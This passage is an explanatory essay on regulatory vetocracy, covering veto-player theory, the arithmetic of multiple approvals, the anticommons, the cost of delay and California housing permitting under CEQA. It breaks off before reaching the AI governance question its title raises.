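# Regulatory vetocracy: how review processes accumulate veto points in housing, infrastructure and energy, and whether AI governance could follow

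## What a veto point is and why review was added

A vetocracy is a system of government in which so many people and bodies can stop or delay a decision that little gets decided. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama popularized the term in the early 2010s, while writing about Congress's failure to agree on a budget. Writers on housing, transport and energy have since applied it to projects such as blocks of flats, railways and power lines that most people in government say they want, but that spend a decade or two in the permit process or never get through it.

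Most of those permits exist for a decent reason. In the 1960s and 1970s legislators, above all in the United States, gave citizens, courts and specialist agencies new powers to examine projects in advance, because builders had done a good deal of damage over the previous two decades. Together, these well-meant rules came to cause paralysis. That history now matters beyond construction, because governments are deciding what review, if any, the developers of the most capable AI models and the owners of data centres should have to pass.

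### Points and players

A veto point is a step in a process at which someone can stop a project or delay it indefinitely. A veto player is a person or body at such a step whose agreement is needed to change the status quo.

The term "veto player" comes from George Tsebelis, a political scientist who wanted to compare legislatures that otherwise have little in common. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, separated institutional veto players, which a constitution creates (in the United States, the president, the House and the Senate), from partisan ones, the parties that a coalition government cannot do without. Italy and the United States both have many veto players by this count, while Britain and Greece have one each. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes all of them will accept.

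Ellen Immergut's *The rules of the game* shows why an interest group's opportunities to block a law can matter more than its strength. It compares France, Switzerland and Sweden, where governments proposed much the same national health insurance schemes and leading private doctors disliked them for much the same reasons. The Swedish doctors seemed strongest because they were the scarcest, at about 89 per 100,000 people in the late 1950s against 141 in Switzerland, and nearly all of them belonged to one association. Yet they lost, and Sweden ended up with the most socialised system of the three. The Swiss doctors won, although all three main Swiss parties backed national insurance, because Swiss law allowed a referendum and voters rejected the scheme. Immergut argues that a law must be approved at each decision point in turn, so an interest group needs only one point where it can get the law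 rejected.

Tsebelis and Immergut were both writing about legislation, so their terms need some care when applied to building permits. A planning commission that must approve a project is a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, but a neighbour who sues is not, because the project can go ahead without the neighbour's agreement and the neighbour may well lose. The court is still a veto point if the case delays construction for years.

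### What Fukuyama blamed

Fukuyama was using "vetocracy" by November 2011, after a congressional committee had failed to agree on a plan to cut the deficit. Fukuyama (2011) wrote in *Oh for a democratic dictatorship and not a vetocracy* that the constitution's checks and balances had "metastasised". *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), an essay for *The American Interest*, gave the full three-part diagnosis, which Fukuyama reworked for *Foreign Affairs* as *America in decay* (2014).

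American courts do work that civil servants do elsewhere. When Congress passed its civil rights and environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s, it did not trust the new agencies to enforce them alone. It widened standing, the legal right to bring a particular lawsuit, and left much of the enforcement to private parties. Private enforcement cases rose from fewer than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. Disputes that Swedish or Japanese officials would settle in consultation with the interested parties go to trial in America, where the outcome is uncertain and the losing side can often try again.

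The second part is the growth of interest groups. Fukuyama counts 175 registered lobbying firms in Washington in 1971 and about 2,500 ten years later. The third part is the constitution, which spreads power among many bodies. This worked tolerably while one party dominated or the two parties overlapped, but when they are evenly matched and polarised, it lets a minority block nearly anything. In Britain, by contrast, the House of Commons approves or rejects a budget within a week or two of seeing it.

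Distrust of government underlies all three, and the 2013 essay describes how that distrust reinforces itself. Congress and the public do not trust an agency, so Congress binds it with detailed rules. The agency becomes slow and expensive, which confirms the distrust, and Congress adds more rules. Fukuyama thinks that clean air and civil rights need a government to secure them. He objects to the legalistic way America secures them, but does not conclude that there is too much regulation.

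The evidence for Fukuyama's argument consists mostly of well-chosen cases, and some readers doubted the comparison with other countries from the start. In The Dish's *What Broke The Government?* (2013), a round-up of replies on Andrew Sullivan's site, the blogger Andrew Sprung asked whether other rich democracies were coping any better with slow growth and inequality. Britain is also an awkward model for anyone who cares about building, because its Parliament can decide in a fortnight but a local council can refuse a block of flats that breaks no written rule. A country can have few veto players in its legislature and still have many veto points in its permit system, so Fukuyama's argument about legislatures does not establish much about permits.

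The meaning of "vetocracy" has also shifted. In 2013 it meant a constitution that frustrates electoral majorities. Fukuyama's more recent article, *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, applies it to the veto power that corporations, unions, homeowners and non-profit organisations have acquired over particular initiatives since the 1960s. The later sense is the one that fits housing and energy.

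### Refusal, delay, condition, disclosure

People who complain of vetocracy tend to run together four things that can happen to a project. Fukuyama's own examples include all of them.

A refusal at a veto point blocks the activity. Fukuyama recounts how litigation in the early 1990s over the spotted owl, a bird protected under the Endangered Species Act, effectively ended logging on land that two federal agencies managed in the Pacific Northwest.

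Delay is different, and the standard example is the dredging of Oakland Harbor. During the 1970s the Port of Oakland planned to deepen the harbour for a new class of container ship. It needed approval from several federal bodies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, the Army Corps of Engineers and the two agencies responsible for wildlife and marine fisheries, and from their Californian counterparts. Opponents sued over successive plans for disposing of the toxic mud, and the Environmental Protection Agency responded by becoming passive. A final plan emerged in 1994, at many times the original cost estimate, while Rotterdam carried out a comparable expansion in a fraction of the time. In this account, no one ruled that Oakland could not dredge its harbour. The port lacked a lasting decision, which The American Interest's *Our Peculiar Reform Challenge* (2015) calls "closure".

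A costly condition lets a project proceed but makes it slower or more expensive. Federal officials, for example, may buy office furniture only if they follow hundreds of pages of procurement rules. According to Fukuyama, legislators and officials wrote some of these rules after past corruption scandals and others to steer contracts towards small, minority-owned or women-owned firms. Each rule has a defensible purpose, but together they make government purchases slower and more expensive than private ones.

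A duty to publish or report does not block anyone from acting. The Pentagon must send Congress annual reports under nearly 500 mandates, none of which expires. Writing them takes a great deal of staff time, but no weapon or base has to wait for Congress to approve the reports.

These categories call for different remedies, but one can turn into another. A delay that outlasts the developer's loan becomes a refusal. A duty to publish can also become a source of delay. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 told federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and take them into account. For a time this was a fairly modest duty. But anyone who thinks the agency answered a comment inadequately can sue, and a major rule can attract hundreds of thousands of comments, so agencies now spend a long time preparing for lawsuits. Publication alone would not have caused this delay, which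 came with the right to have a judge decide whether the agency had published and answered well enough.

### What the review laws answered

It would be easy to read all this as a story of foolish legislators. The record of the 1950s makes that hard to sustain.

Under the Housing Act of 1949, the federal government paid most of the net cost when a city bought and cleared a district it had labelled a slum. Cities used the money to demolish whole neighbourhoods, many of them Black, and often gave the residents nothing comparable in return. After 1956 the federal government also paid 90% of the cost of interstate highways, and state engineers routed many of them through similar neighbourhoods, where land was cheap and residents had little political influence. Meanwhile, factories and city sewers discharged waste into rivers under weak state rules. In June 1969 an oil slick caught fire on the Cuyahoga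 River in Cleveland, which had burned before.

Robert Moses, who ran much of New York City's public construction from appointed posts and never won an election, routed one mile of the Cross Bronx Expressway through East Tremont, a neighbourhood of working families in sound, affordable apartment buildings. According to Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974), 1,530 families had to leave. The residents organised, found engineers, and proposed an alternative route a short distance away that would have spared nearly all of their homes. Moses refused to change the route, and the city's governing board approved it after hearing the residents. No statute required Moses to study the alternative or explain why he rejected it. Historians have since disputed how much of the area's later decline the road caused.

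The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, required federal agencies to produce environmental studies with a section on alternatives, which was almost a direct answer to East Tremont. It was one of more than two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws that Fukuyama's 2013 essay counts in those two decades. Environmentalists and consumer advocates copied their reliance on courts from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which had sued to end school segregation because segregationists controlled the southern state governments and could block action in Congress. It won in the Supreme Court in 1954. Lawyers around Ralph Nader, the best known of the consumer advocates, believed that business had captured the agencies meant to regulate it. Fukuyama notes that idealistic graduates who would once have joined the government went to law firms that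 litigated against it.

Experts left to themselves had made mistakes, too. For decades the US Forest Service was the model of a professional agency free of political interference. After a fire in 1910 burned some three million acres and killed at least 85 people, it made putting out wildfires a central aim. Its foresters did not understand that many western forests need periodic fires. Brush and dense young trees built up, later fires burned far hotter and wider, and the agency reversed its policy only in the mid-1990s. The error began while the agency was still largely independent, although Fukuyama tells the story mainly as one of lost independence. The Forest Service needed someone with the standing to contest its science. A veto for the neighbours would not have helped much, since homeowners near the forests lobbied for more firefighting.

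### Bulldozer and vetocracy

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, put the trade-off on a scale in a 2021 essay, *The bulldozer vs vetocracy political axis*. The scale runs from bulldozer, where one actor can do something large, risky and disruptive without asking permission, to vetocracy, where the same act needs approval from many parties, any of whom can stop it. Moses belongs near the bulldozer end and Oakland Harbor near the vetocracy end.

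Buterin mainly argues that this scale is separate from those of left against right and liberty against authority. A government can bulldoze its citizens, and so can a company. Citizens can block a government's railway, and a government can block a citizen from building on their own land. A scale running from freedom to control puts those last two cases on opposite sides, although in both one party stops another from building. It is therefore useful to ask whether an institution is more likely to fail by doing harm or by preventing good.

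The essay also defends vetoes, using an example from Buterin's own field. Bitcoin's users have made its basic rules extremely hard to change, which is much of the reason people trust it with their savings. People will not put years of work into something that another party can rewrite overnight. Buterin thought the digital world had too few vetoes, even though the physical world had too many. He would protect a few basic institutions with strong vetoes and leave more room for bulldozers in what people build on top of them.

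Some evidence from outside cryptocurrency supports this. Tsebelis cites work by Witold Henisz, who found higher growth and investment where the political system could not easily change the economic rules. Tsebelis does not call stability good or bad in general, since people whose civil rights are already law will want them to be hard to repeal, while people ruled by a small minority will want change to be easy. Even The American Interest, which published much of Fukuyama's writing against vetocracy, credited checks and balances with restraining some of President Trump's worst instincts. And Fukuyama warns that when Latin American countries gave presidents emergency powers to overcome gridlock, this often led to new abuses.

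Still, a veto protects only what already exists. It would have served the families of East Tremont well, but it does nothing for people who would have lived in a building that was blocked. Those people seldom know they have lost anything, and even more rarely attend the hearing.

### *Abundance* and *Why Nothing Works*

Two American books brought this complaint to a wide audience in 2025, both by writers sympathetic to active government. Klein and Thompson (2025) argue in *Abundance* that the shortages of homes, clean energy and infrastructure in the United States are largely chosen, because laws written to solve the problems of the 1970s now obstruct what the country needs in the 2020s. They support subsidies that help people pay for housing, health care and college, but fault liberals for neglecting their supply, since subsidizing a scarce good raises its price or forces rationing. Thompson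 told MPR News (2025) that liberalism had gone from a "politics of building" to a "politics of blocking".

In *Why Nothing Works*, Marc Dunkelman, a fellow at Brown University, traces the cause to a change in progressives' attitude to power. He argues that about half a century ago they came to fear "the Establishment" more than they wanted to use government for good, so they set out to restrict what government could do. In his view, the result is a vetocracy in which nearly anyone can block a project, and the resulting failures drive voters towards populists. He calls the impulse to disperse power Jeffersonian and the impulse to concentrate it Hamiltonian, and thinks progressives have moved too far towards the first.

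Neither book denies that the damage was real; Klein and Thompson write that the post-war builders "despoiled the environment". They report that the median American home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and six times in 2020, but this increase alone doesn't show that review made homes more expensive. The two accounts also lead to somewhat different remedies. A legislature can amend old laws if the problem is that they have outlived their purpose, but if Dunkelman is right, reformers who still distrust power would write much the same rules again.

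## How separate approvals add up to a block

Opponents of dredging Oakland Harbor went to court, but a project can also stall when nearly everyone involved supports it. The classic study of how this happens, *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984, first published in 1973), traces the fate of a public works plan in the same city. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, set aside about $23 million for the plan, chiefly to build an aircraft hangar and a terminal. A private company would lease space, expand, and hire workers from the city's minorities.

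*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) describes a federal programme for which almost nothing had happened on the ground after several years, even though Congress had appropriated the money, local officials seemed favourable and there was hardly any open conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky attributed the failure to everyday causes. Many participants had to approve or clear each step, and their agreements then had to hold. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points, many of which involved several participants, so the programme needed 70 separate agreements in all.

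They then calculated a project's chance of getting every approval it needs. If it needs n approvals, each has the same probability p, and the result of one doesn't affect the others, the probability of getting them all is pⁿ.

| Chance of each approval | 10 approvals | 30 approvals | 70 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 3% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 49% |

An office that approves 95 applications in every 100 can fairly deny that it obstructs much. But if a project has to pass 30 such offices, it fails about four times in five. For a project with 70 approvals to have a 90% chance, each office could refuse only about one application in 665. (All this applies when every approval is necessary; if a majority were enough, the results would be very different.)

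*Can Implementation Work?* quotes Pressman and Wildavsky's view that the cards are "stacked against things happening", and that it is remarkable when new programmes work at all. The conflict between this view and the many federal programmes that do work became known as the Pressman-Wildavsky paradox.

### Why projects do better than the formula

The weakest assumption is that approvals are independent. Two agencies that read the same engineering report tend to reach the same verdict, and a mayor's support may sway several offices at once. If 30 offices each approve 95% of projects and all refuse the same 5%, then 95% of projects get through. If they refuse different projects, possibly none get through. Each office's approval rate is the same in both cases, so knowing those rates only narrows the overall rate to somewhere between zero and 95%.

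Elinor Bowen's 1982 reply to the paradox focused on the assumption that approvals are independent. Bowen replaced the fixed p with conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each approval given the ones already obtained, and reached a much more optimistic result. Suppose the first of ten approvals has an 80% chance, the second 90%, the third 95% and the other seven 99% each, because nobody wants to stop a project that everyone else has accepted. The project then has a 64% chance of success, compared with 11% for ten independent approvals at 80% each.

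Bowen also allowed for persistence, since an applicant can often return with a better proposal after a refusal. If each of 30 offices grants 95% of applications and reconsiders each refusal once, with the same odds, the chance of getting all 30 approvals rises from 21% to 93%. The second figure is probably too high, because an office that refused for a good reason will often refuse again. Applicants can also package their requests, so that 30 clearances become five decisions. Or they can drop the part of the project that needs the most permissions, which improves the odds of finishing something but may leave them with a different project from the one they planned.

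*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examines the original model and finds that the "proof" depends on its assumptions and that the range of probabilities has no empirical basis. O'Toole similarly complains that Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards. Both criticisms seem right. The formula pⁿ is unsuitable for estimating the odds for an actual railway, and it doesn't describe Oakland very well either, where the trouble was slow and shifting agreement more than outright refusal. The model still supports a narrower point, that high approval rates at every office are compatible with a low completion rate, so judging whether a permit system works requires counting finished projects.

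### The anticommons

The formula treats each approval as a random event, but the people who give approvals have aims of their own. Economists have a model in which several such people, each pursuing a sensible aim, leave a valuable resource almost unused.

Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, tried to explain why many Moscow shops stood empty while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods. He argued that too many people held rights over each shop for anyone to assemble the permissions to open it. In an anticommons like this, a resource goes to waste because many owners can each keep others out and no one can use it without the agreement of the rest. This is the reverse of a commons, such as an open pasture, which people overuse because none of them can keep the others out.

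Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, supplied the mathematics, using an imaginary car park beside a village. One person sells green permits and another sells red ones, and a driver needs both. More generally, let there be n permit sellers who set their fees independently. If parking were free, a cars would come, and each extra dollar in total fees keeps one car away. The number of cars is then

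Q = a − (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where f₁ is the first seller's fee, f₂ the second's, and so on. Each seller picks the fee that brings in the most money, taking the other fees as given. The best choice is half of whatever remains of a after subtracting the others' fees. When all n sellers choose this way, each charges a/(n+1), and the number of cars that park is also a/(n+1).

If a = 100, a single seller (n = 1) charges $50, 50 cars park and the seller collects $2,500. With four sellers (n = 4), each charges $20, so a driver pays $80 in total, 20 cars park and the sellers collect $1,600, or $400 each. Drivers and sellers are both worse off than if the four had agreed to charge $12.50 each, which would have earned each seller $625.

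Each of the four sellers ignores the losses that a higher fee causes the others, though none is greedier than the single owner. A seller who adds a dollar to a $20 fee drives away one car and loses about $20, which the extra dollar from each remaining car roughly makes up. But the other three sellers lose the $60 that car would have paid them. As the number of sellers grows, the number of cars falls towards zero. *Fragmentation in Property*, which develops a more general model, likewise finds that underuse rises steadily as ownership becomes more fragmented, and that it is worse when the pieces are worth more together than apart.

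Buchanan and Yoon were most interested in the symmetry with the ordinary commons. If the same four people could each let cars in but not keep any out, 80 cars would use the lot and its value would again be $1,600. (The values match exactly only when demand is a straight line, as it is here.) Economists had studied overuse for most of a century but paid little attention to underuse. Buchanan and Yoon thought that environmental authorities with a right to exclude had prevented some valuable development as well as some harmful development, and that both economists and environmentalists had neglected the valuable development that was lost.

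Buchanan and Yoon apply this argument to permits for housing, where several overlapping agencies can each prevent construction, and for a proposed resort in Sardinia that needed permission from a tourist board, a hotel and restaurant agency and a wildlife agency, among others. A reviewer's demand for fewer storeys or a new road junction works like a fee, although planning officers do not usually take money for themselves. Each reviewer makes demands without accounting for what the others will ask, and developers do make such concessions to get consent.

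Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that officials may not be trying to maximise anything like revenue, and that the law may let them refuse only with cause. Either would make the model less accurate, and a rule requiring cause could make the outcome much better. On the other hand, the sellers in the car park can merge or agree on a joint price, a remedy that may not work with people who object on principle. Someone who thinks a wetland should stay as it is may refuse any compensation.

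Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, also disputes the Moscow example. He argues that kiosks were common because credit was scarce and they cost less to set up than shops, and that taxes, corruption and organised crime discouraged people from running larger businesses. If so, the empty shops would have stayed empty under a single owner. This does not affect the algebra, but it shows that when a resource with many veto holders sits idle, it is easy to assume that the vetoes are the reason.

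### When one more veto player matters

The permit sellers all want money, but veto players in government tend to want different things. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, analysed this with the "winset" of the status quo, the set of policies that can replace the present one. When every veto player must agree, the winset is the set of changes that all of them prefer to the status quo.

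Suppose a town limits buildings to four storeys. Each veto player has a preferred limit and, given two options, favours the one closer to it.

- The mayor would like ten storeys. Four is six storeys away from that, so the mayor prefers anything between four and 16 to the present limit.
- The council would like eight, and prefers anything between four and 12. The changes that both accept therefore run from four to 12.
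- A heritage board would like five, and accepts only limits between four and six. If it gets a veto, the range shrinks to four to six.
- A fire authority would like seven, and accepts anything between four and ten. Giving it a veto as well changes nothing, because it already likes everything the others could agree on.
- A residents' association would like three, and accepts only limits between two and four. With its veto, no change satisfies everyone and the limit stays at four.

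A new veto player can shrink the set of acceptable changes or leave it the same, but cannot enlarge it, because every proposal must still satisfy all the earlier players. Wikisum's *Tsebelis*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 2002 book, describes a player like the fire authority as "absorbed" by the others. This corrects the pⁿ formula, in which every extra approval lowers the odds. A second reviewer whose aims oppose the first's can be enough to block every change, while a tenth who shares the concerns of the other nine may add little except delay.

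A small winset is nearly as bad for reformers as an empty one. Once the heritage board has a veto, the town can agree on at most two more storeys. Tsebelis points out that if making a change is burdensome, the players will not bother with one that benefits them only slightly. The town may well decide that one extra storey is not worth a year of hearings and keep the old limit, even though every veto player would prefer a new one.

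The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. When only the mayor and the council have vetoes, a mayor who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose ten storeys, and the council will accept because it prefers ten to four. If the council makes the offer, the town gets eight. Once the heritage board also has a veto, the mayor can get nearly six and the board can get five, so making the offer gains less.

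Tsebelis qualifies this by noting that players compare a proposal with what will happen if they fail to agree, which may be worse than the present. When an old power station is about to close, blocking its replacement does not preserve the current electricity supply. In such cases, delay does harm even if everyone eventually agrees.

### What waiting costs

Economists measure that cost by discounting. A dollar that arrives in T years is worth 1/(1+r)ᵀ dollars today, where r is the annual return the money could have earned elsewhere.

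Suppose a developer spends $10 million on designs, studies and an option to buy land, and can recover none of it. When the last permit arrives, the project will be worth $16 million, net of remaining costs. At a discount rate of 8%, that $16 million is worth $13.7 million today if the permits take two years, $10.9 million if they take five, and $9.3 million if they take seven. If they take more than about six years, the developer would have done better not to start. At a rate of 12%, which is plausible for a risky project, that limit falls to a little over four years.

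The risk of refusal makes this worse. If the developer has a 90% chance of approval, the longest tolerable wait at 8% falls from six years to less than five. If the project needs ten independent approvals, each with a 95% chance, its chance of getting them all is about 60%. Its expected value is then 60% of $16 million, or $9.6 million, which is less than the project costs even if all ten decisions come without delay. A developer who calculates this will not apply, so the project is never counted as a refusal and the reviewing offices' approval rates stay high.

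Delay can still be worth its cost. In this example, the first year of waiting costs about $1.2 million, but a one-year review with a one-in-ten chance of catching a $20 million mistake saves $2 million on average. Even the developer should want that review, without counting any benefit to the neighbours or the river. A long wait is harder to defend when it results from the order of the reviews and does not improve their quality.

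Suppose five agencies must each spend a year reviewing the project. If they review it one after another, the reviews take five years and the project is worth $10.9 million today. If they all review it at the same time, the reviews take one year and the project is worth $14.8 million today, and each agency still has a full year to study it.

Reviews seldom run so evenly. If each independently has an 80% chance of taking one year and a 20% chance of taking three, the five take seven years on average in sequence. In parallel, the project waits only for the slowest, which takes 2.3 years on average. As in the Oakland example, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that all five finish within a year is 0.8⁵, or only 33%. Parallel review still makes the project worth building. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the project is worth $13.4 million today if the reviews run in parallel, but only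 $9.4 million, less than the developer's outlay, if they run in sequence.

Running reviews at the same time does not change the odds of approval, since pⁿ is the same in any order. It also means paying for all five even if one ends in refusal, so it can make sense to start with a quick review that is likely to find a fatal problem. Some reviews also depend on each other. If the wildlife agency moves the route of a road, the flood and noise studies may have to start again. If one round in three ends with a change that reopens every review, a project will need 1.5 rounds on average, but one project in nine will need three or more.

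## Housing: approval by discretion

On 10 October 2017 the developer of Florence Towne Apartments, 51 affordable flats in South Los Angeles, applied to the city's planning department. The city declared the building fit to live in on 1 July 2022. Gabriel and Kung (2024), in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, use the project as an example from their records of 2,677 apartment projects that received permits between 2010 and 2022. The planners took 119 days to approve the project, the building department took 323 days to issue a permit, and construction took 1,260 days. Approval took 465 days in total, less than the local average of 652.

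The planning department gives discretionary approval, which means officials may refuse a permit or attach conditions to it even when the project meets the written rules. The building department gives by-right approval, so it must grant a permit to any project that meets the written rules, even if neighbours object.

### From zoning to the courtroom

A developer who wanted to build 60 flats on a Los Angeles shopping street in those years faced a zoning code that fixed what the site could hold and how tall the building could be. Adding an extra storey required a variance, which zoning officials could refuse by finding that the ordinary limit caused no unnecessary hardship. Soltas and Gruber (2026) report in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* that about three quarters of projects with 20 to 49 flats went through planning review, because developers so often asked for variances.

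The 60-flat building needed planning approval even if it respected every limit, because any project with 50 or more homes went to site plan review. Officials could refuse the design or demand changes if they thought its height, bulk or setbacks incompatible with the surroundings. Compatibility cannot be measured, so the developer could not know in advance what would pass. Gabriel and Kung estimate that this review added 106 days.

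Planners also had to apply the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which requires state and local agencies to identify a project's significant environmental effects and ways to reduce them. They could declare the project exempt, as they did with Florence Towne, or issue a mitigated negative declaration, a finding that changes to the project would prevent any significant harm. They could also require a full environmental impact report, including alternatives to the project, and reject the project if the developer refused a feasible way to reduce the harm. A full report added 504 days on average, but only 28 of the 2,677 projects needed one.

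Some requests went to the City Planning Commission, whose appointed members heard public comment before voting. They could reject a project as inconsistent with the city's general plan, or approve it with fewer storeys. This step added another 193 days. San Francisco went further and let anyone who paid a fee ask its planning commission to review a project that broke no rule.

A neighbour who lost could appeal to one of seven area planning commissions, also made up of political appointees, by arguing that the planners had made an error or abused their discretion. Opponents could then take objections to the environmental study to the elected city council. According to Soltas and Gruber, opponents appealed about one in five environmental reviews. In San Francisco, such an appeal halted a 495-flat tower planned for a car park at 469 Stevenson Street. The planning commission had approved the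 tower in July 2021, but in October the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to send the environmental study back, citing gaps in its treatment of earthquake risk, historic buildings and gentrification.

Finally, an opponent could sue. In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency followed the law, so the plaintiff has to find a defect in the city's study or findings, and showing that the building is a bad idea is not enough. This is fairly easy if the planners issued only a negative declaration, because the court will order a full report when there is substantial evidence for a "fair argument" that the project may do significant harm. A court that finds a defect can cancel the approval until the city corrects it, and even a losing suit can deter lenders while it is pending.

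The developer of a 45-flat building that fitted the zoning could skip all of this and go straight to the building department, which could refuse only for a breach of the written codes. The neighbours got no hearing. Nearly half the projects in Gabriel and Kung's data took this route. They were approved 197 days faster on average, after allowing for size and the particular reviews that other projects needed. A zoning map can overstate how much land is open to such buildings, though. Legal Planet's *New report on housing entitlement in LA* (2019) points out that subdivision law and local specific plans limit what developers can build as of right.

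### How CEQA came to cover private housing

CEQA, which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970, required environmental reports on projects that public agencies carried out, and many officials took this to mean only public works. Mono County therefore did not ask for a report before it approved a private development of condominiums and shops in the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. Local property owners sued. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* (1972), the California Supreme Court ruled that a private development counted as a project under the act if it needed a permit from a public agency. Builders and lenders protested, but within three months the legislature wrote the ruling into the statute, with some exemptions.

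The amended act applies only where officials exercise judgment. If they must issue a permit to any plan that meets the code, an environmental report could not change their decision, so CEQA does not require one. A city that makes its housing permits discretionary therefore gives its planners a veto and also subjects projects to CEQA review and to lawsuits from anyone willing to go to court. *The High Cost of Producing Multifamily Housing in California* (Ward and Schlake, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, describes blocking infill housing (new homes on vacant or underused urban land) as the most common use of CEQA in recent decades, citing Jennifer Hernandez, a lawyer who represents developers. Some plaintiffs want bargaining leverage more than a better environmental report. In 2025, California exempted much infill housing from the act.

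The same kind of lawsuit has also protected things most people would want protected. In 2020 Lake County approved Guenoc Valley, a resort with about 1,400 homes in hills that had burned repeatedly. An environmental group sued, and the state's attorney general joined the case. In 2022 a judge overturned the approval because the county had not properly studied how thousands of extra people would affect evacuation in a wildfire. Another developer planned 1,375 homes at Banning Ranch, a former oilfield on the coast at Newport Beach. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the city's report had failed to identify the sensitive habitat on the site, and conservation groups later bought the land.

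The people at greatest risk in a fire at Guenoc Valley would have included the buyers of the new homes, which suggests that review doesn't serve only existing residents. But both sites were large and mostly undeveloped. An equivalent danger is much harder to find in 60 flats on a shopping street, where the main effects are shade, traffic and competition for parking. Planners can still learn facts from hearings that they would otherwise lack, such as that a drain floods or that the developer would evict tenants.

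### Who speaks, and who is absent

The people who supply those facts are unrepresentative of their towns. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, read the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns and matched thousands of people who spoke about housing projects to the voter file. Compared with other voters, the speakers were older, had lived in town longer, and were more likely to be male and to vote in local elections. About three quarters owned their homes, compared with just under half of all registered voters. About 63% of speakers opposed the project under discussion and about 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, most Massachusetts voters voted to keep a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass some local rules.

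Minutes show who spoke, but not how much the boards listened. Still, the gap between speakers and residents is large enough to make a hearing a poor guide to local opinion, and easier access does not seem to close it. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) studied councils that ended remote access after the pandemic and found that fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. The public may not want a different mix. When de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities, respondents preferred to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Telling them about the imbalance made them only slightly more interested in hearing from a renter.

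The best-known explanation of why homeowners turn up to oppose new housing comes from William Fischel, an economist at Dartmouth College, in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001). For most owners the house is by far their largest asset, and they cannot spread the risk as they could with shares. A household that puts $100,000 of savings into a $500,000 house loses half of those savings if the price falls by 10%, and no insurer will cover a fall caused by a block of flats next door. Owners may therefore oppose a project that would probably do them no harm, to avoid the small chance of a large loss. Fischel also saw a benefit in this concern for house prices, which leads owners without children to vote for good local schools.

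Future residents have the opposite interest, but most live elsewhere and have no local vote. The developer partly represents them, since their rent pays for the building, but opponents outnumber the developer at the hearing.

The homevoter account fits the Massachusetts minutes well, but it cannot be complete. An owner whose lot could hold ten flats might gain a lot from looser rules, and some opponents don't own homes. Michael Hankinson's *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?* (2018) found that renters in expensive cities often opposed new market-rate housing near their own homes, even when they supported more building across the city. Many of them feared that the new housing would raise nearby rents.

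### What the process costs

Los Angeles has an unusual market in which some landowners obtain every permit for a building and then sell the land with the permits attached, so the price of approval can be estimated. Soltas and Gruber tracked parcels advertised more than once and compared price changes for those that had gained permits with changes for those that had not. Developers paid 50% more, or about $48 per square foot, for vacant land with permits. Architects' and engineers' work typically costs about 13% of the value of the raw land, so most of the premium is for the approval rather than the drawings. Developers who bought approved land were also about ten percentage points more likely to finish within four years than those with similar projects without approval, who finished 35% of the time.

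From these figures, Soltas and Gruber calculate that permitting explains about a third of the gap between home prices and construction costs in Los Angeles. That share includes both the technical permit and the discretionary stage, so discretion alone must account for less. Investors may also seek permits for the sites where permits are worth most.

Gabriel and Kung simulated a 25% cut in approval times for the projects that developers had started, and found that 11.9% more homes would have been complete by November 2022. Developers should also start more projects if they expect a shorter and more predictable wait. The pattern of past starts across the city's 15 council districts suggested an increase of 20.9%. Gabriel and Kung put the combined gain at 33%, although their formula, 1.209 × 1.119 − 1, gives 35%.

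The 11.9% figure is more reliable than the estimate for new starts, which is a correlation, and opponents who lost one way to delay a project might find another. But the data include only projects that received a permit, so they leave out every building that never got through review. (A Los Angeles business group paid for part of the research.) Gabriel and Kung also found a bottleneck unrelated to neighbours, the need for new underground power connections. Removing that need would have saved 46,957 unit-years, where one unit-year means one home finished a year sooner. That is nearly as many as the 48,085 that making every project by-right would have saved.

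A comparison between states reflects more causes. Ward and Schlake collected the actual costs of more than 100 apartment projects, and RAND's *Why Is It So Expensive to Build Affordable Homes in California?* (2025) summarises the results. The figures below are rounded averages for privately financed buildings.

| | Texas | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per apartment | $150,000 | $240,000 | $430,000 |
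| Months before construction | 13 | 21 | 28 |
| Months of construction | 14 | 16 | 21 |
| Local development fees per apartment | $800 | $12,000 | $30,000 |

Earthquake rules explain only about 6% of the difference in construction costs between California and Texas, energy rules about 7%, and wages between 6% and 10%. The study offers weaker support than the summary suggests for the claim that time is "the biggest thing driving up California apartment costs". Ward and Schlake estimate that building as fast as in Texas, with nothing else changed, would cut California's costs by about 8%, whereas matching Texas's costs would take a cut of about 65%. They expect the true saving to be larger because faster approval would free workers and equipment for other projects, which is plausible, but they did not measure this effect.

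All the privately financed projects came from one large builder, and the timing estimates are based on 50 of them. California's cost per square foot is 2.3 times that of Texas in the report's summary but 2.7 times in its main text, so the exact multiple is unreliable, though the ranking of the three states is much more reliable.

### Do supply limits explain expensive cities?

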